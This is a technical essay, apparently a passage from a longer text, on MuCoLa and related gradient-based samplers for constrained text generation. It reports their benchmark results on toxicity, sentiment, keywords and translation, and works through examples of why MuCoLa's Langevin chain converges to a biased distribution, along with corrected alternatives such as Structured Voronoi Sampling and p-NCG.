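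Without the noise, the update is ordinary gradient descent, which finds one low-energy text. Adding noise of this size turns it into Langevin dynamics, a standard way to sample from a distribution using only the gradient of its logarithm. Z is constant, so it drops out of the gradient. In tests on 100 prompts, changing how the first draft was chosen barely affected the diversity of the outputs, so the diversity comes mainly from the noise.

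The projection in the last operation keeps the draft close to real language. When Kumar and colleagues left it out, most low-energy solutions were garbled. But the projection also prevents small movements from adding up, so a token changes only if a single step carries its vector more than halfway to another token's embedding. Suppose that embeddings had one dimension and three tokens lay at 0, 1 and 3. If the gradient moves a vector from 1 to 1.8, the nearest token is still the one at 1, so the projection moves the vector back there. If the noise adds another 0.5 in the same step, the vector lands at 2.3 and the projection moves it to the token at 3.

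### Thresholds and multipliers

The simplest way to include constraints is to add them to the energy with fixed weights, as *COLD Decoding* does. The weights are hard to choose when the constraints have different scales, and they continue to affect the text after it is good enough. A fixed weight on toxicity, for example, can keep lowering fluency for ever smaller reductions in toxicity.

MuCoLa uses thresholds instead. Each constraint is a function fᵢ(x), with lower values for better texts, and the requirement is fᵢ(x) ≤ εᵢ. The energy is

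U(x) = −log p(x) + Σ λᵢ · (fᵢ(x) − εᵢ)

where each multiplier λᵢ starts at zero and changes during the run:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + α · (fᵢ(x) − εᵢ))

While the text violates a constraint, the bracket is positive and the multiplier rises, so the constraint increasingly influences the gradient. Once the text meets the threshold, the bracket is negative and the multiplier falls until it reaches zero, leaving only −log p(x). This scheme comes from MuCoCo (*Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, 2021), which used it to search for a single best output under as many as six constraints.

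MuCoLa normally updates the multipliers only every 20 steps, with α = 1, so that they do not fluctuate too much while the noise is high. If the draft stops changing while it still violates a constraint, the algorithm updates that constraint's multiplier at every step until the draft starts changing again.

In the toxicity experiment, the classifier's probability of toxicity had to be below 0.01, and the constraint used the logarithm of that probability. At a probability of 0.5, the violation is log(0.5/0.01), or 3.9, and three updates raise the multiplier to 11.7. If the probability then drops to 0.001, each update lowers the multiplier by 2.3, so the multiplier needs six updates, or 120 of the 250 steps, to return to zero. (This calculation omits a damping term that MuCoLa adds for stability.) A draft that meets its constraints late may therefore still have positive multipliers at the end.

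### Noise, stopping and the choice of output

The noise parameter β starts at 5.0, falls by about 4.5% per step to 0.05 over the first 100 steps, and stays there for the remaining 150. With a step size of 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate falls from 1 to 0.1. The early noise lets the draft change freely, and the later steps, with less noise, leave time to turn it into a fluent sentence.

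This schedule affects what the method samples. In standard Langevin dynamics, with small steps and no projection, a fixed β samples texts with probability proportional to exp(−U/β). This is the intended distribution, exp(−U), when β is 1, but at 0.05 it becomes exp(−20U), which puts almost all its probability on the texts with the lowest energy. In the standard theory, lowering β towards zero therefore turns sampling into a search for the minimum of U, although Kumar and colleagues write that it produces samples from exp(−U).

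The rules for stopping and choosing an output also favour likely texts. If the draft stops changing and meets all constraints, the algorithm raises the step size over 40 steps to check that the steps were not too small. If the draft still doesn't change, the algorithm returns it. If the run reaches the last step without settling, it returns the most likely text among those that occurred at least five times. If there is none, it starts again. If the restarts also fail, it ignores the constraints and returns a text that the base model wrote from left to right with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens, here those that together hold 96% of the probability.

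Choosing the most likely text seen during sampling, instead of the text at a step fixed in advance, shifts the output distribution in the same direction as low noise does.

### Fixed length and shared embeddings

MuCoLa cannot add or remove tokens during a run, so the length L must be chosen correctly beforehand. For some tasks, Kumar and colleagues ran the algorithm at several lengths and chose among the results, or let the base model continue MuCoLa's output from left to right.

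MuCoLa also requires more of the classifier than FUDGE does, because the base model and all constraint models take the same vectors as input and so must share one embedding table. An off-the-shelf classifier with its own table will not work. Kumar and colleagues took RoBERTa, a pretrained network with about 125 million parameters, and replaced its table with that of GPT2-Large. They added a linear map that shortens GPT-2's vectors to the length RoBERTa expects, then trained the network and the map together on labelled comments. The toxicity classifier was about 93% accurate. Anyone who switches to a base model with a different table must retrain the classifier.

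### The claim of true samples

Kumar and colleagues argue that MuCoLa's low-energy solutions are "true samples from the LM distribution", because the energy reduces to −log p(x) when all constraints hold. They contrast MuCoLa with FUDGE and similar methods, which change the base model's probabilities at every token.

The thresholds define a yes-or-no potential, so true samples would follow σ. We can test whether MuCoLa's samples do by comparing them with rejection sampling from the base model at text length L, which should give the same proportions. With no constraints, MuCoLa should reproduce the base model.

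The argument shows that the energy eventually has the right form, but not that the procedure samples from it. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) argues that the projection alone prevents correct sampling. Du and colleagues still considered MuCoLa the best starting point for a correct sampler because it is simple and produces relatively fluent sentences, but they found no practical way to add a Metropolis–Hastings correction to it directly.

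The original experiments measured control, fluency and diversity, but did not compare proportions. They used a perplexity close to that of unsteered text as a sign of faithful sampling.

### Toxicity and sentiment

For the toxicity experiment, Kumar and colleagues used GPT2-Large, which has 774 million parameters, and followed the design that Liu and colleagues had used for DExperts. They generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and an external service, Perspective API, scored the continuations for toxicity. The second column below gives the score of each prompt's most toxic continuation, averaged over all prompts. The third gives the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored above 0.5.

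| Method | Worst toxicity | Prompts with a toxic text | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| FUDGE | 0.437 | 37.1% | 13.0 | 0.78 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.82 |
| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 8.8% | 29.9 | 0.82 |

MuCoLa controlled toxicity about as well as DExperts and far better than FUDGE. Its perplexity was also the closest to the unsteered model's, if that was 25.5. The paper also gives 38.6, which would make DExperts the closest, but this is probably a copying error because it matches the unsteered model's perplexity in the sentiment experiment. FUDGE's very low perplexity may come partly from its recommended settings, since Yang and Klein drew each token from only the ten most likely.

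Three annotators compared pairs of continuations from the two best methods, MuCoLa and DExperts, for 200 prompts and mostly rated them equal. On toxicity, 8.5% of ratings favoured MuCoLa and 9.5% favoured DExperts. The figures were 22.5% and 23% for fluency, and 22.5% and 19% for staying on topic.

Kumar and colleagues also varied the threshold on 100 of the prompts. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced the share of prompts that produced a toxic text from 26.8% to 9.4%, and perplexity fell slightly, from 32.1 to 28.8. They concluded that MuCoLa, unlike the baselines, does not trade fluency for control.

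The sentiment experiment, which aimed for a positive tone, was much smaller, with 15 prompts and 20 continuations for each prompt at lengths of 12, 20 and 50 tokens. The table shows results for 20 tokens. The most broadly trained of three external classifiers measured the share of positive texts. All methods learned from the same film reviews, but the method in the last row also uses a second classifier trained on Yelp reviews.

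| Method | Positive texts | Perplexity | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large, unsteered | 61.3% | 38.6 | 0.88 |
| FUDGE | 79.3% | 10.3 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 99.7% | 268.7 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 95.4% | 55.4 | 0.87 |
| MuCoLa, one classifier | 88.0% | 27.9 | 0.82 |
| MuCoLa, GeDi-style classifier | 93.3% | 45.6 | 0.78 |
| MuCoLa, DExperts-style models | 93.7% | 32.2 | 0.80 |
| MuCoLa, two classifiers | 96.0% | 28.9 | 0.74 |

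The GeDi and DExperts rows allow a fairly direct comparison of sampling methods, because MuCoLa used the same kinds of scoring model. MuCoLa scored a few points lower on control but produced much more predictable text. It also worked without any trained classifier. When GPT2-Large itself scored the tone, by comparing the text's likelihood after a positive and a negative description, 93.0% of the outputs were positive.

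However, the texts in every MuCoLa row were less varied than the unsteered ones, and the gap grew at 50 tokens. With one classifier, perplexity was 15.3, compared with 36.3 for unsteered GPT-2, and distinct-3 was 0.76, compared with 0.94. Many of the longer texts ended in repetition. Kumar and colleagues explain that language models give repetitive text a high probability and that MuCoLa is designed to find probable text.

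This explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that MuCoLa produces true samples. A faithful sampler would repeat itself only as often as the base model does in positive texts. Since about 61% of the unsteered texts were already positive, restricting the model to positive texts should not change its style much. The threshold may have been stricter than the external classifier, which could allow a larger change, but the low-noise phase and the preference for likely outputs are a simpler explanation for the repetition.

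### Keywords and translation

A keyword requirement is harder to express as a smooth function than a classifier's score. For each position in the draft, MuCoLa computes how close the vector is to the keyword's embedding, compared with all other embeddings. It then picks a position at random, favouring those already close to the keyword, and the gradient moves that position's vector towards the keyword's embedding. For each keyword, Kumar and colleagues derived a threshold that the draft can meet only if it contains the keyword.

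They tested this with GPT2-XL on CommonGen, where the model has to write a text containing four or five given words. One of the baselines was NeuroLogic, a form of beam search that favours texts with the required words. Three annotators rated the fluency of 200 outputs on a three-point scale.

| Method | Texts with all keywords | Perplexity | Human fluency rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroLogic | 91.0% | 28.6 | 2.53 |
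| COLD | 94.5% | 55.0 | 2.07 |
| MuCoLa | 99.7% | 23.5 | 2.29 |

MuCoLa had the lowest perplexity, but people found NeuroLogic's sentences more fluent. One reason is the selection procedure. Kumar and colleagues ran MuCoLa at lengths of 10, 20 and 40 tokens, with three restarts for each, let GPT-2 continue the text up to 40 tokens, and kept the passing output with the lowest perplexity. The ordinary continuation lowers the perplexity of the whole text even if the part with the keywords is awkward. One published example begins "The bean pour bowl roast is a machine", which has all five required words in its first eight.

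For translation, the base model was an English-to-German system, and each of 414 translated sentences had to include one to three prescribed technical terms. Ordinary beam search used 85.3% of the terms, NeuroLogic 97.2% and MuCoLa all of them. Translation quality hardly differed, with BLEU scores of 32.9, 33.5 and 33.1. MuCoLa tried eleven lengths for each sentence, starting from the length of the ordinary translation, and kept the result with the highest average log-probability per token.

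MuCoLa handled conflicting constraints poorly. When Kumar and colleagues asked for a positive text containing a word typical of negative texts, or the reverse, it failed about 90% of the time.

The method is also slow, taking 15 to 20 times as long as left-to-right generation. Each step updates all positions at once but needs a forward and a backward pass through the base model and the constraint models.

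### Beyond GPT-2

These 2022 results come mainly from language models that are very small by current standards, and later tests of MuCoLa have mostly used the same model family. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, reran it as a baseline with constraint models built on GPT2-Large embeddings. On 1,000 toxicity prompts, the average worst toxicity score was 0.269, broadly in line with the original result. In the sentiment task, perplexity was 34.8, and two external classifiers gave the texts average positive probabilities of 0.84 and 0.90.

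The keyword results were far worse. All of MuCoLa's texts contained the keyword, but their perplexity was 475, and a grammar classifier gave them an average probability of 0.25 of being grammatical. Pynadath and Zhang's own method included the keyword in 99% of texts with a perplexity of 23. Their task differed from CommonGen because the model had to continue a prompt and use a keyword from a given topic, so the two experiments do not contradict each other. But the rerun suggests that the task and the selection among runs contributed a good deal to the low perplexity reported in 2022.

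Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, applied MuCoLa to a newer model. Their constraints required or banned certain pieces of code, such as a check that an array index is within bounds. They studied seven open models with up to 34 billion parameters, but could use MuCoLa only on StarCoder2-3B because they needed a model with the same embeddings for input and output. (Kumar and colleagues had suggested that the output embeddings alone would be enough if the two differ.) The original settings did not suit this model, so Fu and colleagues cut the minimum step size from 0.1 to 0.03, raised the multiplier's step size from 1 to 10 and allowed 500 iterations.

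Only 46% of the resulting programs worked, compared with 71% for nucleus sampling without constraints. Of the working programs, 67% were secure, compared with 52% for nucleus sampling. The share that was both correct and secure was therefore almost the same, at 40% and 39%. A constrained form of beam search reached 60%. Fu and colleagues explain that code constraints span many tokens and that MuCoLa confuses similar punctuation marks such as "[" and "(". They also point out that a safety check must come before the operation it protects. A keyword in an English sentence, by contrast, can go in many places.

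The most similar method tested on larger models is SEA, from *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* by Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025). It applies Langevin steps to Llama 3 and 3.2 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the gradient of a reward model. SEA works on logits instead of embeddings, gives the reward a fixed weight and starts from a response written by the base model. Its relative improvement over the next-best method was up to 77.5% on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and up to 16.4% on the MATH problems. Yuan and colleagues typically ran fewer steps than the chain would need to converge, so these gains are evidence that gradients can find high-reward responses in large models, but not that the responses follow the target distribution.

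## Why MuCoLa's chain settles on the wrong distribution

Running a Markov chain for longer removes its bias only if the chain converges to the target distribution σ. MuCoLa's chain generally converges to a different one, and in small examples the error can be computed exactly.

### What convergence requires

A chain converges to σ if it is ergodic and each step leaves σ unchanged. Ergodic means that the chain can reach every text from any start and does not move through the texts in a fixed cycle. Du and colleagues call the second condition invariance.

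The usual way to secure invariance is detailed balance. If P(x → y) is the probability that a chain now at text x is at text y one step later, the condition is:

σ(x) · P(x → y) = σ(y) · P(y → x) for every pair of texts x and y

When the chains are distributed according to σ, the left side is the share of them that moves from x to y in one step, and the right side is the share that moves from y to x. If these shares are equal for every pair of texts, each text's probability stays the same. Detailed balance is stricter than necessary, because each text's gains and losses can also balance when chains move around a loop of several texts.

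A Metropolis–Hastings correction imposes detailed balance on almost any method of proposing moves. Let q(y | x) be the probability of proposing y from x. The algorithm accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, σ(y) · q(x | y) / [σ(x) · q(y | x)])

and otherwise stays at x. This thins out the larger of the two flows until it equals the smaller one.

With fixed energy and noise, MuCoLa's basic update is ergodic because Gaussian noise can move a vector into the neighbourhood of any token. But the update does not leave the target distribution σ unchanged.

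### A text of one token

Suppose that a text consists of a single token, −1 or +1, and that the embeddings are these two numbers. The energy is U(x) = −0.5x, so the target gives +1 a share of e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) = 0.731. The gradient is −0.5 at both tokens. With β = 1 and η = α/2, MuCoLa's update becomes

x ← Proj(x + α/4 + √α · z)

where the projection returns +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The chain changes token when a step crosses zero, which happens with these probabilities:

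- from −1 up to +1: Φ((α/4 − 1)/√α)
- from +1 down to −1: Φ(−(1 + α/4)/√α)

Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. In the long run, as many chains move up as down, so the share of chains at +1 is the probability of moving up divided by the sum of the probabilities of moving up and moving down. The table follows chains that start at −1.

| Step size α | Chance of moving up | Chance of moving down | Share of +1 after 10 steps | After 250 steps | In the limit |
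|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.010 | 0.211 | 0.633 |
| 1 | 0.227 | 0.106 | 0.670 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| 2 | 0.362 | 0.144 | 0.714 | 0.715 | 0.715 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.159 | 0.759 | 0.759 | 0.759 |
| Target | | | | | 0.731 |

When α = 1 and 73.1% of the chains are at +1, as the target requires, 7.7% of all chains move down in the next step and only 6.1% move up. The share at +1 drops to 71.5% and keeps falling until it reaches 68.2%. A Metropolis–Hastings correction would hold the share at 73.1% by accepting every upward move and 79% of the downward ones.

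The table also separates two errors that look alike in a finished sample. With α = 0.1, the share after 250 steps is 0.211, far from 0.731. Most of that gap comes from stopping too early and would close with a longer run, but the last 0.098 would remain however long the chain ran. With α = 1, ten steps are almost enough for convergence, and later steps hardly change the result. A chain's mixing time is the number of steps it needs, from the worst starting point, to come within a chosen distance of its stationary distribution. A short mixing time doesn't show that the stationary distribution is the right one.

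The bias of ordinary Langevin dynamics disappears as the step size shrinks, but here the share of +1 tends to 0.622. The noise only has to carry the vector to the midpoint between the tokens, because the projection moves it the rest of the way regardless of the energy over that second half. The odds of +1 therefore tend to e^0.5, the square root of the correct odds, e.

Large steps cause the opposite error, and at α ≈ 2.64 the chain gives the correct 0.731, but only because of how the tokens are spaced. If the tokens move to −2 and +2 and the slope halves, both energies and the target stay the same, but the chain with α = 2.64 now gives the token that was at +1 a share of only 0.667. In a real vocabulary, some tokens have close neighbours and others do not, so a step size that suits one pair will be wrong for another.

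### What the update leaves out

MuCoLa uses the gradient of the energy at the current tokens but never the energy itself. A second energy for the one-token text, 0.25x − 0.25x³, also has a slope of −0.5 at both tokens, so MuCoLa would run exactly the same chain. But this energy is 0 at both tokens, so its target is an even split. *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text* (Du, Amini et al., 2024), a revised version of the 2023 paper, gives the general form of this argument. Infinitely many energies share the same gradients at the embeddings but define different targets, and the chain can converge to at most one of those targets.

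The problem can arise with real language models as well as contrived formulas. Between two token embeddings, the energy is whatever the network computes for vectors that match no token. Training does not directly constrain the network's output for those vectors, so the slope of the energy at one token's embedding may poorly predict the energy at another's.

The projection adds another error, which depends on how crowded the embedding space is. Du and colleagues imagine that "water" and "beer" have the same energy, but that slang words such as "hooch" and "booze" lie close to "beer". A noisy step from "water" towards "beer" may end up nearer to one of the slang words, while "water" has no such close neighbours to interfere with a step the other way. MuCoLa then moves from "beer" to "water" more often than back, although detailed balance requires equal flows. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* describes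 the projection as neither volume-preserving nor time-reversible. It collapses the whole region around an embedding to one point, and the next step starts from that point, so the chain cannot retrace its path.

Rejecting some of the moves would correct this, but MuCoLa accepts every one. Deciding which moves to reject requires q(y | x), the probability that the noisy step from x lands in the region where y's embeddings are the nearest. In the one-token example, each region is half of a line, and Φ gives the probability. In GPT-2, each token's region is a many-sided shape in roughly a thousand dimensions. Computing even the volume of such a shape exactly is intractable in general, and Du and colleagues found that approximate algorithms barely worked beyond 100 dimensions.

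### A target that changes during the run

So far the energy and the noise have been constant. The full algorithm changes both, which causes further departures from σ.

Kumar and colleagues base their claim of true samples on the multipliers' return to zero. But a multiplier of zero removes the constraint, so the chain moves toward the distribution of the unsteered base model, which includes texts that fail. A positive multiplier favors some passing texts over others. In the toxicity task, where the constraint uses the logarithm of the classifier's probability, a multiplier of 2 favors a text with a toxicity probability of 0.0005 over one with 0.005 by a factor of 100, relative to the base model. Both are below the threshold of 0.01, so σ would keep their relative probabilities the same as in the base model. To define σ, the energy would have to be infinite for every text that fails and equal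 to −log p(x) for every text that passes, which no finite multiplier can achieve.

The multipliers depend on the path the chain has taken, so the probability of the next move is no longer a fixed function of the current text. The convergence theorem for a chain over texts therefore does not apply.

Lowering the noise favours low-energy texts, but it also slows the chain down. With β reduced from 1 to 0.05, MuCoLa's final setting, the one-token chain with α = 1 would in the long run spend more than 99.99% of its time at +1, the token with the lowest energy. But from −1, its chance of moving up is now only about 0.0004 per step. About 6% of the chains that are at −1 when the noise reaches this level would leave within the remaining 150 steps. The result therefore depends heavily on where the chain was when the noise fell.

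### Measuring the bias

Du and colleagues tested a simpler version of MuCoLa, with constant noise and with fixed weights instead of multipliers, so their results isolate the error of the update itself.

One test used a toy language model with five tokens arranged in a ring, each −1 or +1. Physicists know it as an Ising model. The energy is

U(x) = −0.42 · (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁)

so neighbouring tokens tend to agree. There are only 32 texts, and the two in which all tokens agree hold 33% of the probability between them. With so few texts, Du and colleagues could write out every transition probability of MuCoLa and compute its stationary distribution exactly, without running the chain. They did this for step sizes from about 0.1 to 100. Some came fairly close to the target in total variation distance, but none matched it.

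This calculation shows that more time would not bring the chain to the right distribution. The toy model is also an easy case for MuCoLa, because its two tokens are evenly placed and neither has a more crowded neighbourhood. When Du and colleagues ran the samplers for 500 steps, MuCoLa's distance from the target levelled off, while the others converged, including a plain Metropolis sampler that uses no gradients. They had chosen MuCoLa's step size, 1.5, to minimise average energy rather than distance from the target, so with a different step size MuCoLa might have levelled off closer to the target.

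For a real language model, nobody can compute the stationary distribution, so Du and colleagues compared energies. They ran each sampler 100 times, starting from random tokens, to generate unconstrained 20-token texts from GPT-2. They took the correct average energy from 2,000 ancestral samples, which follow the model's distribution exactly. MuCoLa's average energy fell at first but levelled off before reaching the correct value. Two samplers with a Metropolis–Hastings correction reached it quickly.

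Such a plateau alone is weaker evidence than the exact calculation, because a chain can also level off when it is stuck and needs far more steps. A wrong average energy does show that the texts at that stage do not follow the target, but a correct average would not prove that they do. Du and colleagues call the average for exact samples the minimum possible value, but a sampler that always returned the single most likely text would have a lower average energy.

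*Structured Voronoi Sampling* reports an error in the opposite direction. Amini and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on restaurant reviews and compared the perplexities of 100 samples from each method with those of 1,000 ancestral samples. All the methods came similarly close to the ancestral samples, but MuCoLa produced too many of the most typical texts and too few unusual ones. In the one-token example, the same update can err either way, giving the low-energy token too little weight with small steps and too much with large ones. The two experiments also differed in their models and tuning, so we cannot tell from them which direction is typical.

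### COLD and its soft tokens

*COLD Decoding* avoids projecting at every step by running the whole chain in a continuous space. Each position has a vector of logits with one entry per vocabulary token. The softmax of this vector gives a soft token, such as 70% "water" and 30% "beer", and the base model receives the average of the token embeddings weighted by these probabilities. The chain starts from the logits of the model's greedy output and usually takes 2,000 Langevin steps. The noise falls in stages from 1 to 0.01, which Qin and colleagues describe as a transition from exploration to optimisation.

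Qin and colleagues state that the chain converges to the distribution proportional to exp(−U). Even if it does, that distribution is over soft sequences, not texts. Du and colleagues point out that it can be very different from σ, the distribution over texts, even when both have the same formula in the numerator. The probability of a text under σ depends on the energy at one point, while the probability of ending up near that text in the continuous space depends on the energy at all the points around it.

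In the one-token example, a perfect continuous sampler for exp(0.5x), confined to the interval from −1 to +1, returns a positive number 62.2% of the time. Rounding to the nearest token therefore gives +1 a share of 0.622 instead of 0.731. Without the confinement, the energy −0.5x keeps falling as x grows, so the chain would drift to the right indefinitely and almost always return +1. COLD's weighted averages prevent this drift because they always lie between the real embeddings.

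COLD's fluency energy also differs from −log p(x). It is the cross-entropy between the base model's next-token probabilities and the soft token. This is lowest when the two are identical, so the term favours blends of tokens, which real text cannot contain. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a soft token with the same mixture has an energy of 0.61. A soft token that puts 99% on the likelier token has an energy of 1.39, and the energy grows without limit as the mixture approaches a single token.

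Converting the soft sequence back to text changes the distribution again. COLD works from left to right, choosing from the base model's k most likely next tokens the one with the highest logit in the soft sequence. For some tasks, it also adds required words to the candidates. This keeps the text fluent, as Qin and colleagues intended, but the choice is deterministic and does nothing to restore the proportions of σ. In the exact Ising comparison, a sampler similar to COLD ended up far from the target. Du and colleagues suggest that MuCoLa's closer approximation may explain why it generates better text.

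Some later methods choose tokens directly. Pynadath and Zhang do so to improve the balance between fluency and control and to reduce the computation needed for decoding. Lin (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, uses the gradient to score every token in the vocabulary and draws one from the softmax of the scores. Drawing real tokens removes the need to round, but it does not by itself produce detailed balance. The gradient still only estimates how the energy would change.

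### When a biased chain is good enough

A chain that converges to the wrong distribution may be the better choice if it gets near the target sooner. *Austerity in MCMC Land* (Korattikara, Chen and Welling, 2013) made the general case for this in statistics, where each accept-or-reject decision can require a pass over a huge dataset. The expected squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance. When computing time is limited, a slightly biased chain with faster steps can reduce the variance by more than it increases the squared bias.

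Suppose the task is to estimate the share of +1 in the one-token example, and that an exact sampler costs ten times as much per independent sample as MuCoLa with α = 2. The typical error, measured as the root of the expected squared error, depends on the budget:

| Budget | Exact sampler | MuCoLa, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 exact or 1,000 biased samples | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 exact or 100,000 biased samples | 0.004 | 0.016 |

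The biased sampler is twice as accurate on the small budget but nearly four times less accurate on the large one, where almost all of its error comes from bias.

Korattikara and colleagues recommend algorithms with a "bias-knob", a setting that reduces the bias towards zero as more computing time becomes available. In ordinary Langevin dynamics, the step size plays this role. It cannot in MuCoLa, because the chain's limit in the example moves towards 0.622 as the steps shrink. Korattikara and colleagues also prove a bound for their own approximate test. If no acceptance probability is wrong by more than Δ, and each step of the exact chain multiplies its distance from the target by at most η, then the stationary distribution is off by at most Δ/(1 − η) in total variation. An error of 1% with η = 0.9 gives a bound of 10%. With η = 0.999, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the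 largest possible total variation distance. Small errors in each step may therefore add up to a large error in a slow chain.

An experiment in *COLD Decoding* supports the practical side of the argument. The task was to rewrite a story's ending after its beginning had changed, altering as little as possible. COLD was compared with Mix-and-Match, which proposes changes to real tokens and applies a Metropolis–Hastings test. Mix-and-Match made smaller changes, scoring 85 against COLD's 57 on a measure of overlap in the edits, but its endings fitted the new story less well, scoring 65 against 73 on an automatic similarity measure. Qin and colleagues think it became stuck near the original ending. Having the correct limiting distribution is of little use if the chain can't get close to it in the time available. However, the two methods used different base models, and the scores rate single endings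 without testing whether either method samples its target distribution.

Du and colleagues also raise the possibility that the bias might compensate for a faulty energy. If the classifier in the one-token example overrated +1, and the share the user wanted was 0.68, MuCoLa with α = 1 would produce almost exactly that share, while a faithful sampler would reproduce the classifier's error. But the user could not rely on this without already knowing the correct share, and a change to the classifier or the embeddings could make the same bias a second error. In Du and colleagues' experiments on controlled generation, the faithful samplers did better than MuCoLa, so its bias brought no net advantage there.

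## Gradient-based samplers built to reach the right distribution

A Metropolis–Hastings test would remove MuCoLa's bias, but it requires integrals that are intractable in a real embedding space. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* instead changes the continuous target so that rounding to the nearest token doesn't bias the samples. Du and colleagues draw tokens directly from a proposal whose probabilities are easy to calculate. Other samplers use a language model to propose changes.

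### Spreading each token over its region

Every token has a region of the embedding space that lies closer to its embedding than to any other. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (SVS) spreads the token's target probability over this region, which mathematicians call a Voronoi cell. At a point x in the region of token m, the density is

density(x) = σ(m) · g(x) / G(m)

where g is a piece of a Gaussian and G(m) is its total over the region, called the region's measure. Dividing by G(m) makes the density over the region add up to exactly σ(m). A sampler that draws points from this density and rounds them to the nearest embedding therefore returns each token with the right probability. The centre of the Gaussian depends on the gradient at the token's embedding, so the gradient still guides the search. For a text of several tokens, the region is the product of the tokens' regions.

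To sample from this density, Amini and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current point as a particle, gives it a random momentum, and lets it move for a while under a force set by the gradient before drawing a new momentum. If the movement were exact, the sum of the energy U and the kinetic energy (half the squared speed) would stay constant. An accept-or-reject test after each move corrects for numerical errors by comparing this sum before and after. Langevin dynamics is the version with a single step between draws of momentum, usually without the test.

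The density jumps at the border between two regions. An ordinary step passes over the jump without noticing it, the total energy changes, and the test rejects many moves. SVS handles the border as a physical barrier. It splits the particle's velocity into a part along the border, which stays the same, and a part perpendicular to it, with speed v. If the energy on the far side is higher by ΔU, there are two cases:

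- If v² is greater than 2ΔU, the particle crosses and its perpendicular speed becomes √(v² − 2ΔU). This changes its direction, much as light bends when it enters glass.
- Otherwise the particle bounces back with the same speed.

In the one-token text with embeddings at −1 and +1, the target gives +1 a probability of 0.731. If each token's probability is spread evenly over its region, the energy is 1 unit higher on the −1 side. A particle that leaves the +1 region at speed 1.5 crosses and slows to √(2.25 − 2) = 0.5, while one at speed 1.2 bounces back. A particle returning at speed 0.5 speeds back up to 1.5, so the path is reversible. Amini and colleagues proved that these steps also preserve volume, and that with the final test the sampler satisfies detailed balance.

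### The assumption of equal regions

The energy jump ΔU depends on G(m) for the two regions. In a real embedding space, G(m) is the same kind of integral that prevents a correction of MuCoLa. Amini and colleagues assume that all regions have the same measure, so that G(m) cancels, but they acknowledge that this assumption may be false.

Without the division by G(m), a token's share of the samples is proportional to its target probability times the measure of its region. If "water" and "beer" are equally likely, but nearby slang words leave "beer" with a region one fifth the measure of that of "water", then "beer" gets one sixth of the samples instead of half. The errors also multiply across positions. If one 20-token text has regions 10% larger at every position than those of another, the sampler overrepresents it relative to the other by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7.

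The text experiments also used uncorrected dynamics, which omit the final test that the proof requires. The method is therefore exact for small symmetric problems but approximate for language.

The first experiment was such a symmetric problem, with four tokens at the corners of a square, so their regions were equal. The sampler had to draw one token at a time. Amini and colleagues varied the target from nearly uniform to sharply peaked and took 200 samples after 500 preliminary steps. They compared SVS with ordinary Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with a version of MuCoLa to which they added a test based on total energy. That test alone does not make MuCoLa exact, because its projection is not reversible. The samples from SVS came closest to the target, and its advantage was greatest for peaked targets, where the energy jumps are highest. After only 100 steps on the most peaked target, MuCoLa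 still produced the most likely token too rarely. On a cube and then a higher-dimensional cube, all the methods needed more steps, but SVS still came closest to the target.

The evidence from a real model is weaker. In the perplexity comparison with 1,000 ancestral samples from GPT-2, SVS reproduced the share of unusual texts better than MuCoLa. It also did better than Langevin dynamics on the same density, which suggests that the treatment of borders helped. But each sampler supplied 100 texts, so the most unusual 5% are only five texts, and the fit was judged from plotted curves.

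### Drawing tokens directly

MuCoLa draws a point from a Gaussian and rounds it to the nearest token. Du and colleagues keep the Gaussian but evaluate it only at the tokens' embeddings, then draw a token in proportion to these values. If x is the current text and x′ a candidate, both written as embeddings, the proposal is

q(x′ | x) ∝ exp(−½ ∇U(x) · (x′ − x) − D(x, x′) / 2α)

The first term uses the gradient to estimate the change in energy and favours candidates that should lower it. The second penalises distance from the current text, because the estimate is reliable only nearby. D is at first the squared distance, and α is the step size, so a smaller α means a stronger penalty.

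This solves the difficulty with MuCoLa because the proposal's normaliser is a sum over tokens instead of an integral over regions. The formula also separates into one factor per position, so a 20-token text needs 20 softmax calculations over the vocabulary, which can run in parallel, rather than a sum over all possible 20-token texts. The sampler can therefore calculate the probability of each move and of its reverse, as the Metropolis–Hastings rule requires.

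Crowding matters much less. If "water" and "beer" have equal energies and each is equally likely to be proposed from the other, the rule accepts every move between them, no matter how many slang words surround "beer".

The sampler worked poorly on GPT-2 with the squared distance. A few coordinates with large differences dominated the penalty, and the sampler rejected most proposals. Du and colleagues replaced the square with a general power p and tried values from 1 to 2. Lower values worked better, with little difference between 1 and 1.2, so they chose 1, which adds up the absolute differences. They call the method p-NCG, for p-norm constrained gradient.

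In the one-token example with α = 1, the proposal moves from −1 to +1 with probability 0.378 and from +1 to −1 with probability 0.182. The acceptance rule accepts every upward move and 76% of the downward ones, which keeps the share of +1 at the correct 0.731.

### Why small steps cannot replace the test

Accepting every proposal avoids the extra energy evaluation that the test needs. If the steps are small, this still approaches the right distribution for some targets. Du and colleagues proved it for log-quadratic targets, whose energy is a quadratic function of the embeddings. The Ising model is one such target, and the one-token example is a simple special case.

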